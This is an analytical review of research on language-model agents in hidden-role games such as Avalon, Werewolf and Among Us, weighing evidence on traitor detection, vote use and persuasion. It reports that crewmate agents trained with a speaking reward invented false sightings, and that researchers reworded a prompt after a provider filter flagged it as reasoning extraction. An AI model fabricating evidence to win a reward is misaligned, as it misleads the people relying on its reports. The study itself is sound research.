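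Results also varied widely by opponent. In a separate set of games using GPT-4.1, the full agent won 95% against traitors who moved at random, 90% against OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and 70% against DeepSeek-R1. It won only 45% against ReCon, an earlier language agent that prompts its model several times a turn. Each figure comes from 20 games. The floor of about 60% for Graph Only would presumably also be lower against traitors who hid better.

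The ablation supports the claim that a small trained network, combined with the number of traitors, gives a loyal team a respectable win rate even when its language model is poor. It does not give a fair estimate of how much evidence the discussion contained.

### Fifteen games against people

Rahimirad and colleagues then recruited 44 students to play without telling them that some players were programs. In each session, two people played the traitors and a third played a loyal role alongside three agents. Each group played one game with GRAIL agents and one with agents run by o4-mini, and the order varied between sessions. One session was a person short, so a fourth agent took the empty seat.

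The loyal side won ten of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and four of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The paper gives p = 0.054 for the difference, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Its reported statistics fit one particular pattern, in which only the GRAIL team won in eight sessions, only the o4-mini team won in two, and both games ended the same way in five. If so, 0.054 is the one-sided value, which counts only results in GRAIL's favour, and the two-sided value is about 0.11. GRAIL is probably the better agent, but the evidence is weaker than the gap in win rates suggests.

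Votes on proposed teams are more relevant to detection, and GRAIL's had higher F1 scores than those of the loyal human in the same games (p = 0.007, again one-sided). This is a much better comparison than win rates because both players were judging the same teams. It is still imperfect, since people, unlike GRAIL, sometimes vote against their beliefs. F1 also favours players who reject many teams, though GRAIL couldn't have won ten games by rejecting every team.

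Rahimirad and colleagues describe GRAIL as, to their knowledge, the first language agent to beat humans at the game in a controlled study. The humans it beat were novices, and in all but one of its games it had a human teammate. The study had no games with four loyal humans, so we don't know how often students would have beaten the same traitors without the agent.

Participants rated GRAIL's comments as more helpful than the loyal human's (p = 0.035, one-sided). Only the traitors rated the loyal human, because that player couldn't sensibly rate themselves. But the researchers also report that people found many of GRAIL's explanations unpersuasive.

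### Human traitors were harder to read

GRAIL was much less certain about human traitors than about language-model traitors. Against language models, its beliefs peaked sharply near the truth late in the game. Against people, its beliefs still separated traitors from loyal players by the final rounds. Rahimirad and colleagues take GRAIL's lower certainty as a sign that people deceive better than the models do. Another possible explanation is that the model traitors were instructed to fail missions by default, while the students were not.

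The gap between GRAIL's beliefs with and without the language prior was wider in the human games than in games between programs. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that linguistic and behavioural cues matter more against people. If so, the ablation understates the value of talk in games with human players.

There are two reasons for caution besides the small number of games (the 2025 version's plot for human games used four). One is that GRAIL was less certain in the human games, so the same verdict on someone's messages would have changed its beliefs more, even if the messages were no more revealing. With β = 0.2 and other players left out of the calculation, an "increase" moves a belief of 0.50 to 0.70 but moves 0.95 only to 0.98.

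The chat may also have revealed which players were human. Each GRAIL agent normally played with two copies of itself, both loyal, and three people, two of them traitors. An agent that could only tell the copies from the people would clear the copies and raise its suspicion of each person from 0.40 to 0.67, without detecting any lies. The copies wrote repetitively enough for some participants to spot them, and Rahimirad and colleagues noted in 2025 that the agents readily worked out one another's roles. The agents' beliefs about the one loyal human would help show which explanation is right. If the language prior cleared that player too, it reflected something about loyalty, but if it made that player look guiltier, it may have reflected little more than who typed like a person.

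## Do language agents use the voting record?

GRAIL relied on a trained network to read its game record, and language models given Avalon logs without dialogue did about as well as guessing from role frequencies alone. These results suggest that language agents neglect voting histories, but the designers may have left the votes out of the prompt, or the model may have ignored them or drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Designers can easily fix the first problem, but the other two are faults in the model.

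Changing the votes in a log would help tell these failures apart. In the earlier example, a mission by players 1 and 2 failed, and player 3, who is loyal, considered player 4's vote on that team. With the same invented voting rates, the vote should affect player 3's belief as follows.

| Player 4's vote in the log | Probability that player 4 is a traitor |
|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.40 |
| Approved | 0.47 |
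| Rejected | 0.25 |

A model that ignores votes would give the same answer for all three logs. A model that treats anyone who rejects a team as uncooperative might become more suspicious of player 4 when it should become less suspicious.

This is harder with human games because players discuss the votes. If an experimenter deletes votes from the log, the chat still reveals some of them, and if the experimenter reverses votes, the chat contradicts the log.

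### What happened when researchers removed the votes

In Yoo and Kim's Mafia experiment, GPT-4 named at least one traitor in five more samples with the votes than without them. The entire net gain came from transcripts that stopped at day 2. If the votes changed the result in only five of those games, always for the better, luck alone would make all five changes go the same way about once in 16 tries. This is modest evidence that GPT-4 used the votes, although it scored below chance when given only the votes, which suggests that it also misread them.

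In Avalon, GPT-4 did almost as well when Stepputtis and colleagues removed the whole record. It may have got the same information from the chat, so this result doesn't show that it had been ignoring the record.

Models can also misread much stronger evidence than votes, as the two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 did with the failed missions in the puzzle about Eve.

### AvalonBench left the votes out

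An early result from AvalonBench seems to support the neglect claim. The benchmark puts a language model in one seat of a five-player game and rule-based bots in the others. *From Text to Tactic* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) reported that the loyal side won 22.2% of games when GPT-3.5 played an ordinary loyal player, and 38.2% when a bot played instead.

The loyal bot lists the possible pairs of traitors, rules out those that contradict the number of fail cards, and treats the rest as equally likely. It then proposes and approves only the teams most likely to contain no traitor. It ignores votes and conversation.

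Light and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the mission results but not the votes, so that it would have the same evidence as the bots. The model therefore had no voting record to ignore, and votes can't explain the bot's lead because the bot doesn't use them either.

The lead itself is about two standard errors, based on a reported 30 games with GPT-3.5 and 1,000 with the bot. (A win rate of 22.2% isn't possible with exactly 30 games, so the real number must be slightly different.)

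GPT-3.5 correctly judged who was loyal 61% of the time without discussion and 76% with it, compared with 72% for the bot. A player counts as judged loyal if the model gives them at least a 50% chance of being loyal. The published formula appears to include the model's own seat, in which case calling everyone loyal would score 60%. Without discussion, GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have learned almost nothing from the mission results, although the bot did much better using the same results.

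With discussion, GPT-3.5 judged the players slightly better than the bot did but still won less often. Light and colleagues conclude that it could work out who the players were but couldn't turn this into good decisions. The discussion may have made the players unusually easy to identify, because a language model wrote the bots' lines, and Light and colleagues suspect that the speakers gave their identities away. In a separate set of games with GPT-3.5 in every seat, one Assassin openly proposed a team on the grounds that it would make the mission fail.

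### Expert votes in Secret Hitler

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, Bauer (2026) compared the votes of language models with those of experienced human players. Each program took over a human game of Secret Hitler shortly before it ended, nominated a Chancellor, and voted on the proposed government. The table shows how often its vote matched the experienced player's.

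| Program | Votes matching the expert's |
|---|---|
| Rule-based agent | 86.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B, reasoning mode off | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.7% |
| Random agent | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6% |

Bauer's abstract attributes the 59.7% to Llama 3.1 70B, but the results table lists Llama 3.3 70B. Both versions date from 2024. The comparison includes no models in reasoning mode and no leading commercial models.

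The gap between 86.7% and 59.7% can't simply be attributed to neglecting past votes, because the rule-based agent, the program that came closest to the experts, doesn't use them at all. When loyal, it always votes yes. When it plays a traitor, it votes no unless the proposed government includes a traitor.

Its high score may be partly due to which rounds Bauer chose. A game of Secret Hitler usually ends with an elected government, which needs a majority of yes votes. If the programs replayed those final votes, the experts' answer would usually have been yes, so a program that always voted yes might have scored well. Bauer doesn't report that baseline. Across all late rounds of the human games, players voted yes only about half the time.

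The percentages also come from different situations. Bauer scored a vote only if the program had nominated a Chancellor from the same party as the expert's choice, which happened in roughly half the cases for each program. Some of the experts were traitors, so matching their votes doesn't necessarily mean identifying traitors correctly.

Bauer measured that more directly in five-player games against bots that keep a reputation score for each player. After every round, each model privately named everyone else's role, and "unknown" counted as wrong. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, was right 44.3% of the time when playing as a loyal player, compared with 36.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Bauer puts random guessing at 37.5%, but two of the other four players are loyal, so a model that always answered "liberal" would score about 50%. So overall accuracy is a poor guide to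 how well the models found traitors. The DeepSeek model correctly named the ordinary Fascist 61.2% of the time and Hitler 36.1% of the time, while Llama 3.3 named Hitler only 5.5% of the time.

Two further measures concern how well the models play: how often a judge fails to identify a traitor's role, and how much each action changes an estimate of which side is ahead. Neither measures how a model interprets other players' votes.

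### Chain of thought and memory

Bauer also tested two ways to improve Llama 3.3 70B's play. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before acting, lowered its overall win rate from 55.8% to 44.7%. Giving it a memory of its earlier reflections and choices raised the win rate by 0.7 points. Neither made it more accurate at identifying roles when it was a loyal player. Its accuracy was 43.1% without either, 43.0% with chain of thought and 38.8% with memory.

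With a little over 100 games per configuration, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a modest benefit could easily go unnoticed. Llama 3.3 with chain of thought and memory won 46.0% of its games in Bauer's main experiment and 54.5% in the ablation, a gap larger than most of the effects the ablation was meant to measure.

These results give no sign that chain of thought or memory helps this model, but they don't show whether a better record of the votes would help. The memory contained the model's own reflections, which may have omitted or distorted the votes. No configuration removed the votes or presented them more clearly.

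The voting record may also contain less evidence when language models play. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, voted yes on 94.8% of governments, and on 99% of those in the first three rounds. The human average was 53.1%. Players who approve nearly every government reveal little by voting, so an agent playing with them would lose little by ignoring their votes.

### Adding a running estimate in Werewolf

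*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with nine-player Werewolf. Every living player receives the public history of speeches, votes, deaths and claims. In some games, the agents also receive a summary of who is most likely to be a werewolf, which a separate program calculates from these events and each agent's private knowledge.

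The program changes its belief about each player by adding

weight of the event × direction of the evidence × credibility of its source

to the log-odds, which are the logarithm of the probability that the player has a given role divided by the probability that they don't. Suppose a loyal player starts by giving each of the eight others a probability of 0.375, since three of them are werewolves. An event that adds 0.5 to one player's log-odds raises this to about 0.50. If the source is only half as credible, the event adds 0.25 and the probability rises to about 0.43. Gao and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the results are not exact Bayesian probabilities.

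The experiment compared 200 games with the summary to 200 without it, using the same random seeds and the same DeepSeek model for every player. The loyal side won 39.0% of the games with the summary and 20.5% of those without it, a difference far too large to attribute to luck. The witch, a loyal player with a single dose of poison, also poisoned someone on her own side in fewer of the games with the summary.

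One explanation is that the agents had been ignoring votes and other events until the program summarised them. But they may have followed the summary's recommendation very little, since their actions matched it only about 21% of the time. Random choice would match it 14% of the time among seven living players and 25% among four.

The loyal side benefited more when only the werewolves received the summary than when only the loyal players did, which is even harder to reconcile with that explanation. Gao and colleagues therefore don't claim that better beliefs caused the extra wins. The additional text may, for instance, have changed how the werewolves behaved.

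The summary combined votes with claims, deaths and the results of the seer's checks, and no version of it removed only the votes. Even if the summary improved the agents' beliefs, we can't tell from the experiment how much they used the votes.

### How AVCORP made its games

*AVCORP* tests several leading models from 2026. The collection contains 250 five-player games without Merlin or any other special role. In each game, one loyal player is the Investigator, and after every round the program playing this role tries to name the two traitors among the other four players.

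Unlike in real play, Saad and colleagues assigned the roles and chose which missions would fail before filling in teams and votes to fit. If a loyal leader's mission was due to fail, the rule made the leader include a traitor, even though the leader couldn't know who the traitors were. Every team also received enough approvals to go ahead. In a real game, players can reject a team, and their reasons may be some of the best evidence in the voting record.

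GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote what the other four players said. Both models were given every player's role and had to write each speaker's lines using an assigned tactic. Of the 4,000 assigned tactics, 1,814 were available only to loyal players and 1,610 only to traitors, so a reader who recognised the tactic would know the speaker's side in 86% of cases. For example, "evidence sharing" was available only to loyal players, although a human traitor might well share evidence to gain trust.

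Saad and colleagues didn't test a detector with only the history or only the discussion. The closest comparison covers the 238 games in which the mission results left more than one possible pair of traitors. Choosing at random among those pairs would be right in 29% of these games. GPT-5.4's written analyses, based on the full history and discussion, named the right pair in 93%.

Saad and colleagues credit this difference to the dialogue, but GPT-5.4 also saw the votes and who had proposed each team. It wrote two analyses of each round, and the judge that chose between them could see the true roles. When both analyses passed all the judge's checks, which happened 79% of the time, the judge was told to prefer the one closer to the truth. The difference therefore includes the value of the votes, the proposals and a second attempt, as well as the dialogue.

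### Would a No vote give a traitor away?

The published rule for generating votes could make some votes far more revealing than those in a human game. Each player has a suspicion score that starts at zero, rises by 1 after each failed mission they were on, and falls by 0.3 after each successful one. Players who are not on the team vote No with these probabilities.

| Voter | Probability of voting No |
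|---|---|
| Loyal, and the team's scores add up to more than 2 | 60% |
| Loyal, and one team member's score is above 1.5 | 40% |
| Traitor, and the team contains no traitor | 20% |
| Anyone else | 0% |

All the scores are zero in the first round, so no loyal player can vote No. A No vote therefore proves both that the voter is a traitor and that the team contains none. If the Investigator isn't on the two-person team, the vote identifies both traitors, because the team members and the Investigator are loyal and only one other player remains. If the Investigator is on the team, two candidates remain for the second traitor.

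The same applies in the second round. If the first mission fails, its two members each have a score of 1, so a team containing both totals exactly 2, which isn't enough to make a loyal player vote No.

However, the one game whose votes appear in the appendix doesn't follow this rule. Players 1 and 4 are the traitors. In round one, player 4 votes No on a team that includes player 1, although under the rule a traitor never rejects a team that contains their partner. In round two, player 3, who is loyal, votes No when nobody's suspicion score is above zero.

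That game may be only an illustration. It has three-person teams in rounds one and three, where the rules require two people, and Saad and colleagues report that no game in the collection breaks the rules on team size. The tactics shown with it, such as "Aggressive Misdirection", also aren't on their list of 37 tactics.

The totals for the whole collection also look inconsistent with the printed rule. Saad and colleagues report exactly one No vote in 32.9% of rounds and two in 1.8%. Half of all rounds are first or second rounds, where the rule allows a No vote only if the team has no traitor, and at most 22.6% of the collection's teams had none. In round three, at least two loyal players usually sit out, so a suspected team should often get two No votes. Because so few rounds had two, the rule could hardly produce exactly one No vote in more than about 28% of rounds.

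The program may therefore have used a different rule from the one in the paper. The collection is public, so anyone could check by counting the first-round No votes from loyal players. Until someone does, a high score on these games could partly reflect votes that identify traitors in a way human votes don't.

### A trained detector on human games

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 225 of the generated games. They first trained it to imitate the written analyses, then rewarded it for naming the right players, among other things. The best version also learned to label each speaker's tactic. It named exactly the right pair in 18 of the other 25 games, compared with 12 for the untrained model given the same prompt.

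The 20 human games that Stepputtis and colleagues collected provide a better test of whether this ability carries over. Here the detector takes the seat of an ordinary loyal player and has five candidates. Over all rounds, the untrained model's F1 score was 0.46 or 0.43, depending on the prompt. The trained versions averaged between 0.53 and 0.60.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because naming all five players every time would score 0.57. The trained versions did better partly by accusing more people. The highest-scoring version named about 2.1 players per round, compared with 1.2 for its untrained counterpart. But its additional accusations were right about half the time, and random ones would have been right about a third of the time, so accusing more people doesn't explain all of the improvement.

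The final answers improved less reliably. Trained versions of the model named exactly the right pair in 20% to 47% of games, while the untrained model did so in 40% with one prompt and 20% with the other. A random guess would be right 10% of the time.

The prompts for the human games also left out some individual votes. The fuller of the two game histories lists every proposed team but gives only the number of votes on each side for rejected ones, so a detector can't learn from it that player 2 rejected four harmless teams.

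The untrained model went from one correct pair to eight when a new prompt gave it this fuller history, but under another set of instructions the same change lowered the number from five to four. The new prompt also explained how to weigh evidence and how many players to name. Under the old prompt, no version named exactly two players in more than 12 of the 20 final answers, so many answers couldn't have been exactly right. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the fuller history.

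### Four models from 2026

Saad and colleagues ran the leading models only on the 25 generated games. The table gives each program's F1 score for finding traitors after each round, and the number of games in which its final answer named exactly the right pair. Naming two players at random would give an average F1 score of 0.50 and about four correct final answers.

| Program | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Right pair at the end |
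|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 18 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 16 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 14 of 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 12 of 25 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 18 of 25 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 12 of 25 |

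The sample is too small for a reliable ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly different prompt. It refused to continue 16 of the games until Saad and colleagues removed references to a "reasoning trace", which the provider's system had flagged as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning.

Only ten games reached round five, so scores for different rounds cover different sets of games, but the published figures are detailed enough to follow those ten. Claude Opus 5.5 named 19 or 20 of the 20 traitors in those games after round four and only 14 after round five. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 14 or 15 to 11. The other two leading models also got worse, although all four had seen another mission, set of votes and discussion.

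The prompt may be partly responsible, because it contains only the last three rounds of the game history. By round five, the votes and mission results from rounds one and two are gone. The model can still read its own answers from the previous two rounds, but it can't check them against the earlier evidence. The trained detector had the same limited history and still named 19 of the 20 traitors after round five, so enough evidence remained for a program that had learned how these particular games work.

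These tests therefore establish only one of the three kinds of neglect for 2026 models, which is missing votes. The prompt leaves out early votes, much as AvalonBench left out all votes three years earlier.

The falling scores could mean that the models also misread the evidence they had, but if so, it isn't clear whether they misread the votes, the missions or the conversation. There is no good evidence here that they ignored the votes. The older results on GPT-4 can't establish whether models released more than two years later did so, and even GPT-4 seems to have used the votes in Mafia.

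*AVCORP* could support a direct test. Researchers could restore the complete history, then delete or reverse the votes in some copies of each game and have a model rewrite any dialogue that mentions those votes. They would first need to replace the voting rule with one based on how people vote. Otherwise, the model being tested could pass by learning only that anyone who votes No in the first round is a traitor.

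## Agents trained to gain from discussion: Among Us and a 2026 game arena

Dialogue should be more useful in Among Us than in Avalon. In Avalon, everyone sees the same votes and mission results, so an ordinary loyal player can argue about what they mean but has almost no new facts to report. In Among Us, each player sees only a small part of the map. If a crewmate sees someone hurrying away from a body, the others can learn about it only if the crewmate tells them.

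Suppose one of five players is an impostor, and Green finds Purple's body at 12:10. Red says Purple was alive in that room at 12:05. Yellow says Blue was with Yellow in another room from 12:04 until Green found the body. Red's report alone clears nobody, and if Yellow's were the only report, Blue could still have killed Purple before 12:04. Together, the two reports place the murder between 12:05 and 12:10, when Blue was somewhere else.

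Green can exclude Blue without deciding whether to trust Red or Yellow. If Blue were the only impostor, Red and Yellow would both be crewmates. If crewmates always report accurately, both reports would then be true, and Blue couldn't have killed Purple. If Blue confirms Yellow's story, the same reasoning clears Yellow and leaves only Red. The argument fails with two impostors, because Blue's partner could supply a false alibi.

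### Rewards for listening and speaking

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to play a text version of Among Us without examples of human conversation. Four crewmates and one impostor move around a grid of three to six rooms. Players see who else is in their room and who is entering or leaving it. Crewmates see nothing while they are working on a task, even if someone is murdered beside them.

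When a player reports a body, each survivor speaks twice before the vote, using at most 20 tokens (roughly 15 words) each time. The crewmates win by ejecting the impostor or finishing their tasks.

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts a model so that it repeats behaviour that earned a reward. Winning is a poor reward for conversation, because a helpful message can come in a lost game. Sarkar and colleagues therefore had the program ask every living crewmate whom they would vote for, once before the discussion and again after each message. It recorded the probability *p* that each gave to the true impostor, and used it in two ways:

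- Listening: each crewmate receives a penalty of −log *p*. The penalty is 1.39 at *p* = 0.25 and only 0.11 at *p* = 0.9.
- Speaking: a crewmate who has just spoken receives a reward equal to the change in the sum of all the living crewmates' *p*.

For example, if a message raises the probabilities that three crewmates assign to the impostor from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker earns 0.6. The reward has the opposite sign for impostors, so they gain by drawing suspicion away from themselves.

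### What doubled the win rate?

Sarkar and colleagues compared several versions on a four-room map. The untrained models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both won less than 20% of their games as crewmates. Training the smaller model only to win helped considerably, but it ended up voting for everyone with equal probability, even when it started from a version that could identify impostors. Adding the listening penalty raised the win rate sharply, and the speaking reward added a little more. The full version won twice as often as the one trained only to win. (Sarkar and colleagues say "nearly doubling" on their poster.)

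The listening penalty trains a crewmate to use everything it knows, including a murder it saw itself, so this result doesn't directly measure how much discussion helps. In a separate test, listening training alone raised the smaller model's accuracy, apparently at naming the impostor, from 20% to 62%. The conversation in its training games came from the untrained model, which mostly rambled, so much of the improvement probably came from what the players had seen themselves.

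Sarkar and colleagues don't report how the fully trained team performs with its chat switched off, which is the comparison that would settle the matter. They also didn't test the speaking reward without the listening penalty. They suggest that the speaking reward added so little because models trained to listen already shared their suspicions without being rewarded for it.

The impostor in these comparisons had learned to predict impostors rather than to deceive. In one sample discussion, it says "It's my hope to remain the Imposter". Sarkar and colleagues then trained crewmates and impostors against each other over several rounds. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, so their skill persisted against opponents trained to exploit it.

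The trained crewmates learned to accuse people directly, and naming a player generally made others more likely to vote against that player. They also passed on sightings, such as "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" when the body was in that room. But they often invented evidence. The speaking reward encourages this because it depends on whether listeners become more suspicious of the true impostor, not on whether the message is true. An invented sighting can still reveal whom the speaker suspects, but it would invalidate the deduction about Blue.

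### Suspicion before and after a meeting

A more direct test compares what crewmates believe before and after they talk. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with AmongUs-X, a text version of the game in which players see only the people in their own room. The experiments used 21 language models, with no additional training, in more than 8,700 games. For every model, crewmates were on average more suspicious of the impostor after the discussion than before.

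Players see nothing new on the map during a meeting, so the meeting must have changed their minds. But the simulator compares claims about locations with its own movement log and tells listeners when it detects a lie. It also rejects many statements about things the speaker couldn't have seen. Human players have neither kind of help. The measure also covers only suspicion of the impostor, so a discussion that made crewmates more suspicious of everyone would look like a success.

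The structure of the discussion also mattered. In AmongUs-X, players normally give testimony, then question one another, then make final arguments. Mirakhor reports that ejection accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.5% without these stages. The accompanying chart shows a smaller fall, from 40.2% to 33.3%, in a measure labelled "ejection success rate".

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a three-dimensional version of Among Us in Minecraft and found that impostors' non-verbal deception, such as pretending to do tasks, contributed more to their wins than their lies in meetings did. Agents limited to their own view could barely play, and impostors made no kills in ten games, so in the main experiments the researchers gave both sides a full map with players' last known positions. Crewmates with such a map have less to learn from witnesses, which may be why talk mattered less.

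### Reading and influence in the AgentEvolver arena

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* separates two skills that a win rate combines: social reading, which is inferring hidden roles or predicting what players will do, and social influence, which is changing how they vote. The researchers trained small open models in the AgentEvolver Game Arena, a platform that runs the games and scores each skill.

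They first rewarded agents only for winning, in six games: Werewolf, One Night Werewolf, Avalon, Secret Hitler, Spyfall and Deception: Murder in Hong Kong. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward (the share of games won) peaked at about 0.88 and ended at 0.38. As in Sarkar and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only wins did not train the agents well.

Rewarding correct inferences worked better. In Avalon, four models began with accuracies between 0.55 and 0.65 at labelling players' teams and finished between 0.69 and 0.78. Labelling everyone loyal would score 0.60 in a five-player game. The paper's Avalon curve for a fifth model, DeepSeek-7B, is a placeholder for an unfinished run. In Werewolf, five models began between 0.29 and 0.47 at identifying the werewolves and finished between 0.38 and 0.65.

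The researchers also tracked accuracy for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as evidence built up during the game. The Avalon scores below are accuracy, and the Werewolf scores are F1.

| Point in the game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, mission 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, mission 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, mission 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
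| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model did worse as it received more evidence, but after training it did much better later in the game than at the start. Later stages include only the games that lasted that long, but this applies to both columns. The evidence included votes, eliminations and mission results as well as talk, so the improvement doesn't show how much the model learned from dialogue.

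One role, Avalon's Assassin, did improve when agents were rewarded only for winning. The trained agents won more often while saying less. They gave short, agreeable answers during the missions and saved their effort for the final guess at Merlin's identity, so a traitor can evidently gain from a discussion by listening.

One of the researchers' two tests of influence used One Night Werewolf. The trained agent played the Minion, who helps the werewolf and tries to direct votes at someone else. The share of votes for the Minion's chosen target rose by 2 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the Minion chose the target, it could also have improved by picking someone the others already suspected.

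The Avalon test avoids this problem. The other agents voted on a proposed team, read one message from the trained agent and then voted again. Training increased how often the second vote went the way the agent wanted, by 11 to 21 percentage points across five models, and the agent's messages moved more players toward that outcome. This is good evidence that words can change votes, but the agent could want a bad team approved as easily as a good one.

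### Better detection or better persuasion?

In Sarkar and colleagues' game, most of the improvement seems to come from detection, because the listening penalty helped far more than the speaking reward. Mirakhor found something similar when different models played one another. Crewmates' win-based ratings correlated at 0.81 with how accurately they judged who the impostors were.

The arena's full games also allow a comparison between reading other players and influencing them. In these games, one trained model controlled every loyal player, and its reward combined reading and influence but not winning. The researchers then tested the trained loyal team in Werewolf against nine models that had not been its immediate training opponents, playing 100 games against each. It won between 72% and 96% of the games, depending on the opponent. Across the nine opponents, the team's win rate had a correlation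 of 0.91 with its accuracy at finding werewolves and 0.49 with how often other players followed its intended vote (both calculated from the published results). Nine opponents are too few to be sure of the difference, and a weak opponent might be both easy to identify and easy to beat.

Persuasion still helps, especially when the speaker has a sound suspicion to pass on. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the instructions given to untrained models in Werewolf. Asking Qwen3-4B to plan how to influence others lowered its win rate from 21% to 12%. Asking it to work out the hidden roles raised the rate to 30%, and asking for both raised it to 34%. The other four models also did best with both instructions, but none of them did worse with the influence instruction alone than with neither.

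### Playing with strangers

Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates trained together could win without learning to discuss anything. In some runs, the crewmates all stayed silent, so only the impostor spoke and was voted out. In others, they waited in the starting room and voted out whoever left, unless they had already witnessed the murder. These habits won nearly every game at first, but they work only if every crewmate follows them and the impostor does not know about them.

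The researchers addressed this by stopping one crewmate from learning during training, which forced the others to work with a partner that wouldn't adopt new habits. This rules out the crudest conventions. But the partner was always the same listening-trained model, so this setup doesn't show that the crewmates could work with people or with agents trained elsewhere.

Shared habits can matter a great deal in other games. Mirakhor's thesis also covers Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and get hints about them from one another. Agents trained with one method averaged 23.9 points out of 25 with the partners they had trained with, but only 3.1 with partners trained separately by the same method. Agents trained with other methods scored almost as well when their partners changed, so the problem can be solved.

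The AgentEvolver experiments leave this question open, because the researchers replaced only the werewolves. All the loyal players were copies of one model and may have recognised one another's writing, as GRAIL's agents may have. A team that voted against whoever sounded different would do well against almost any unfamiliar opponent. The loyal team's win rate in training approached 100%, which was also a sign of the silent convention in Among Us. But its F1 score for finding werewolves was only 0.52 to 0.64 against the new opponents, so it can't have spotted the outsiders every time. Replacing one loyal player with a different model would be a simple way to test whether the team votes against unfamiliar writing.

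*Multi-agent KTO* describes a Werewolf agent trained on games among diverse models, which makes it harder for the agent to rely on habits that only copies of itself share. The agent won an average of 61% of its nine-player games across various models.

Neither Sarkar and colleagues nor the AgentEvolver researchers had people play with their agents. The AgentEvolver researchers did collect 178 blinded ratings of finished Werewolf games, in which the trained team averaged 2.52 out of 5 for overall value and the untrained team 1.43. The difference was smaller for human-like play, where the trained team averaged 2.00 and the untrained team 1.64. The paper attributes all the ratings to invited human participants but mentions a "scalable evaluator" that overlaps with one of the opponent models. If that model rated all 74 matched pairs of games, only 30 ratings came from people. The raters also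 saw every player's role and the loyal players' private beliefs, so their scores don't show whether the agents would have persuaded someone who had to work out the roles during the game.

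## Which signals a traitor can fake, and at what price

Traitors have a reason to copy any words or actions that make other players trust someone. How strongly such behaviour suggests loyalty therefore depends on how much copying it would hurt a traitor's chances of winning. Some behaviour can be copied without harm, while copying other behaviour would lose the traitor the game.

### When free talk is informative

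*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who advises a receiver whose choice affects them both. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth.

In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) works through a simple version in which the truth is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, while the sender wants the action to be higher by *b*. This gives the sender a reason to exaggerate, so the receiver can't believe exact numbers. But the sender can credibly say "low" or "high" if the boundary between them is at 1/2 − 2*b*.

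With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who knows that the number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so senders on either side of the boundary gain nothing by lying. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero and the receiver learns nothing from what the sender says.

According to Wolitzky, when two sides have completely opposed interests, as traitors and loyal players do, talk that carries no penalty leaves both no better or worse off than meaningless babble would. Every player wants the others to believe "I'm loyal," so traitors and loyal players will both say it, which makes it worthless as evidence too.

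Most speakers in these games are loyal and want their listeners to find the traitors, so a reported sighting in Among Us is worth hearing. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that cheap talk can be credible but does not generally lead to efficient outcomes.

### Costs that fall on the liar

Michael Spence's 1973 model of hiring explains how a costly signal can be credible when words are not. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers only 1/2.

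Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, so the education raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs a more productive worker 0.75 and a less productive worker 1.5. Education therefore identifies the more productive workers, because faking it costs the others more than they would gain.

Similarly, a traitor who plays success on an Avalon mission gives the other side a point. Loyal players lose nothing by playing it, because they have to play success and want the point anyway.

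A Seer's claim in Werewolf partly reverses this. An honest Seer who speaks up becomes a target for the werewolves that night, while a werewolf who makes the same claim has nothing to fear from its partner. The AI company Foaster had language models play six-player Werewolf with two werewolves. In one game, the Seer announced their role on the first day. A villager played by Kimi-K2 argued that no real Seer would take such a suicidal risk, and the village voted the Seer out.

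The table ranks the main signals by what they cost a traitor.

| Signal | Cost to a traitor of faking it |
|---|---|
| "I'm loyal", or a vague suspicion | Nothing |
| A false role or sighting | Nothing until someone can check it |
| A vote that can't change the result | Nothing |
| A vote that decides the result | A harmless team goes ahead, or a partner leaves the game |
| Success on an early mission | One point for the loyal side |
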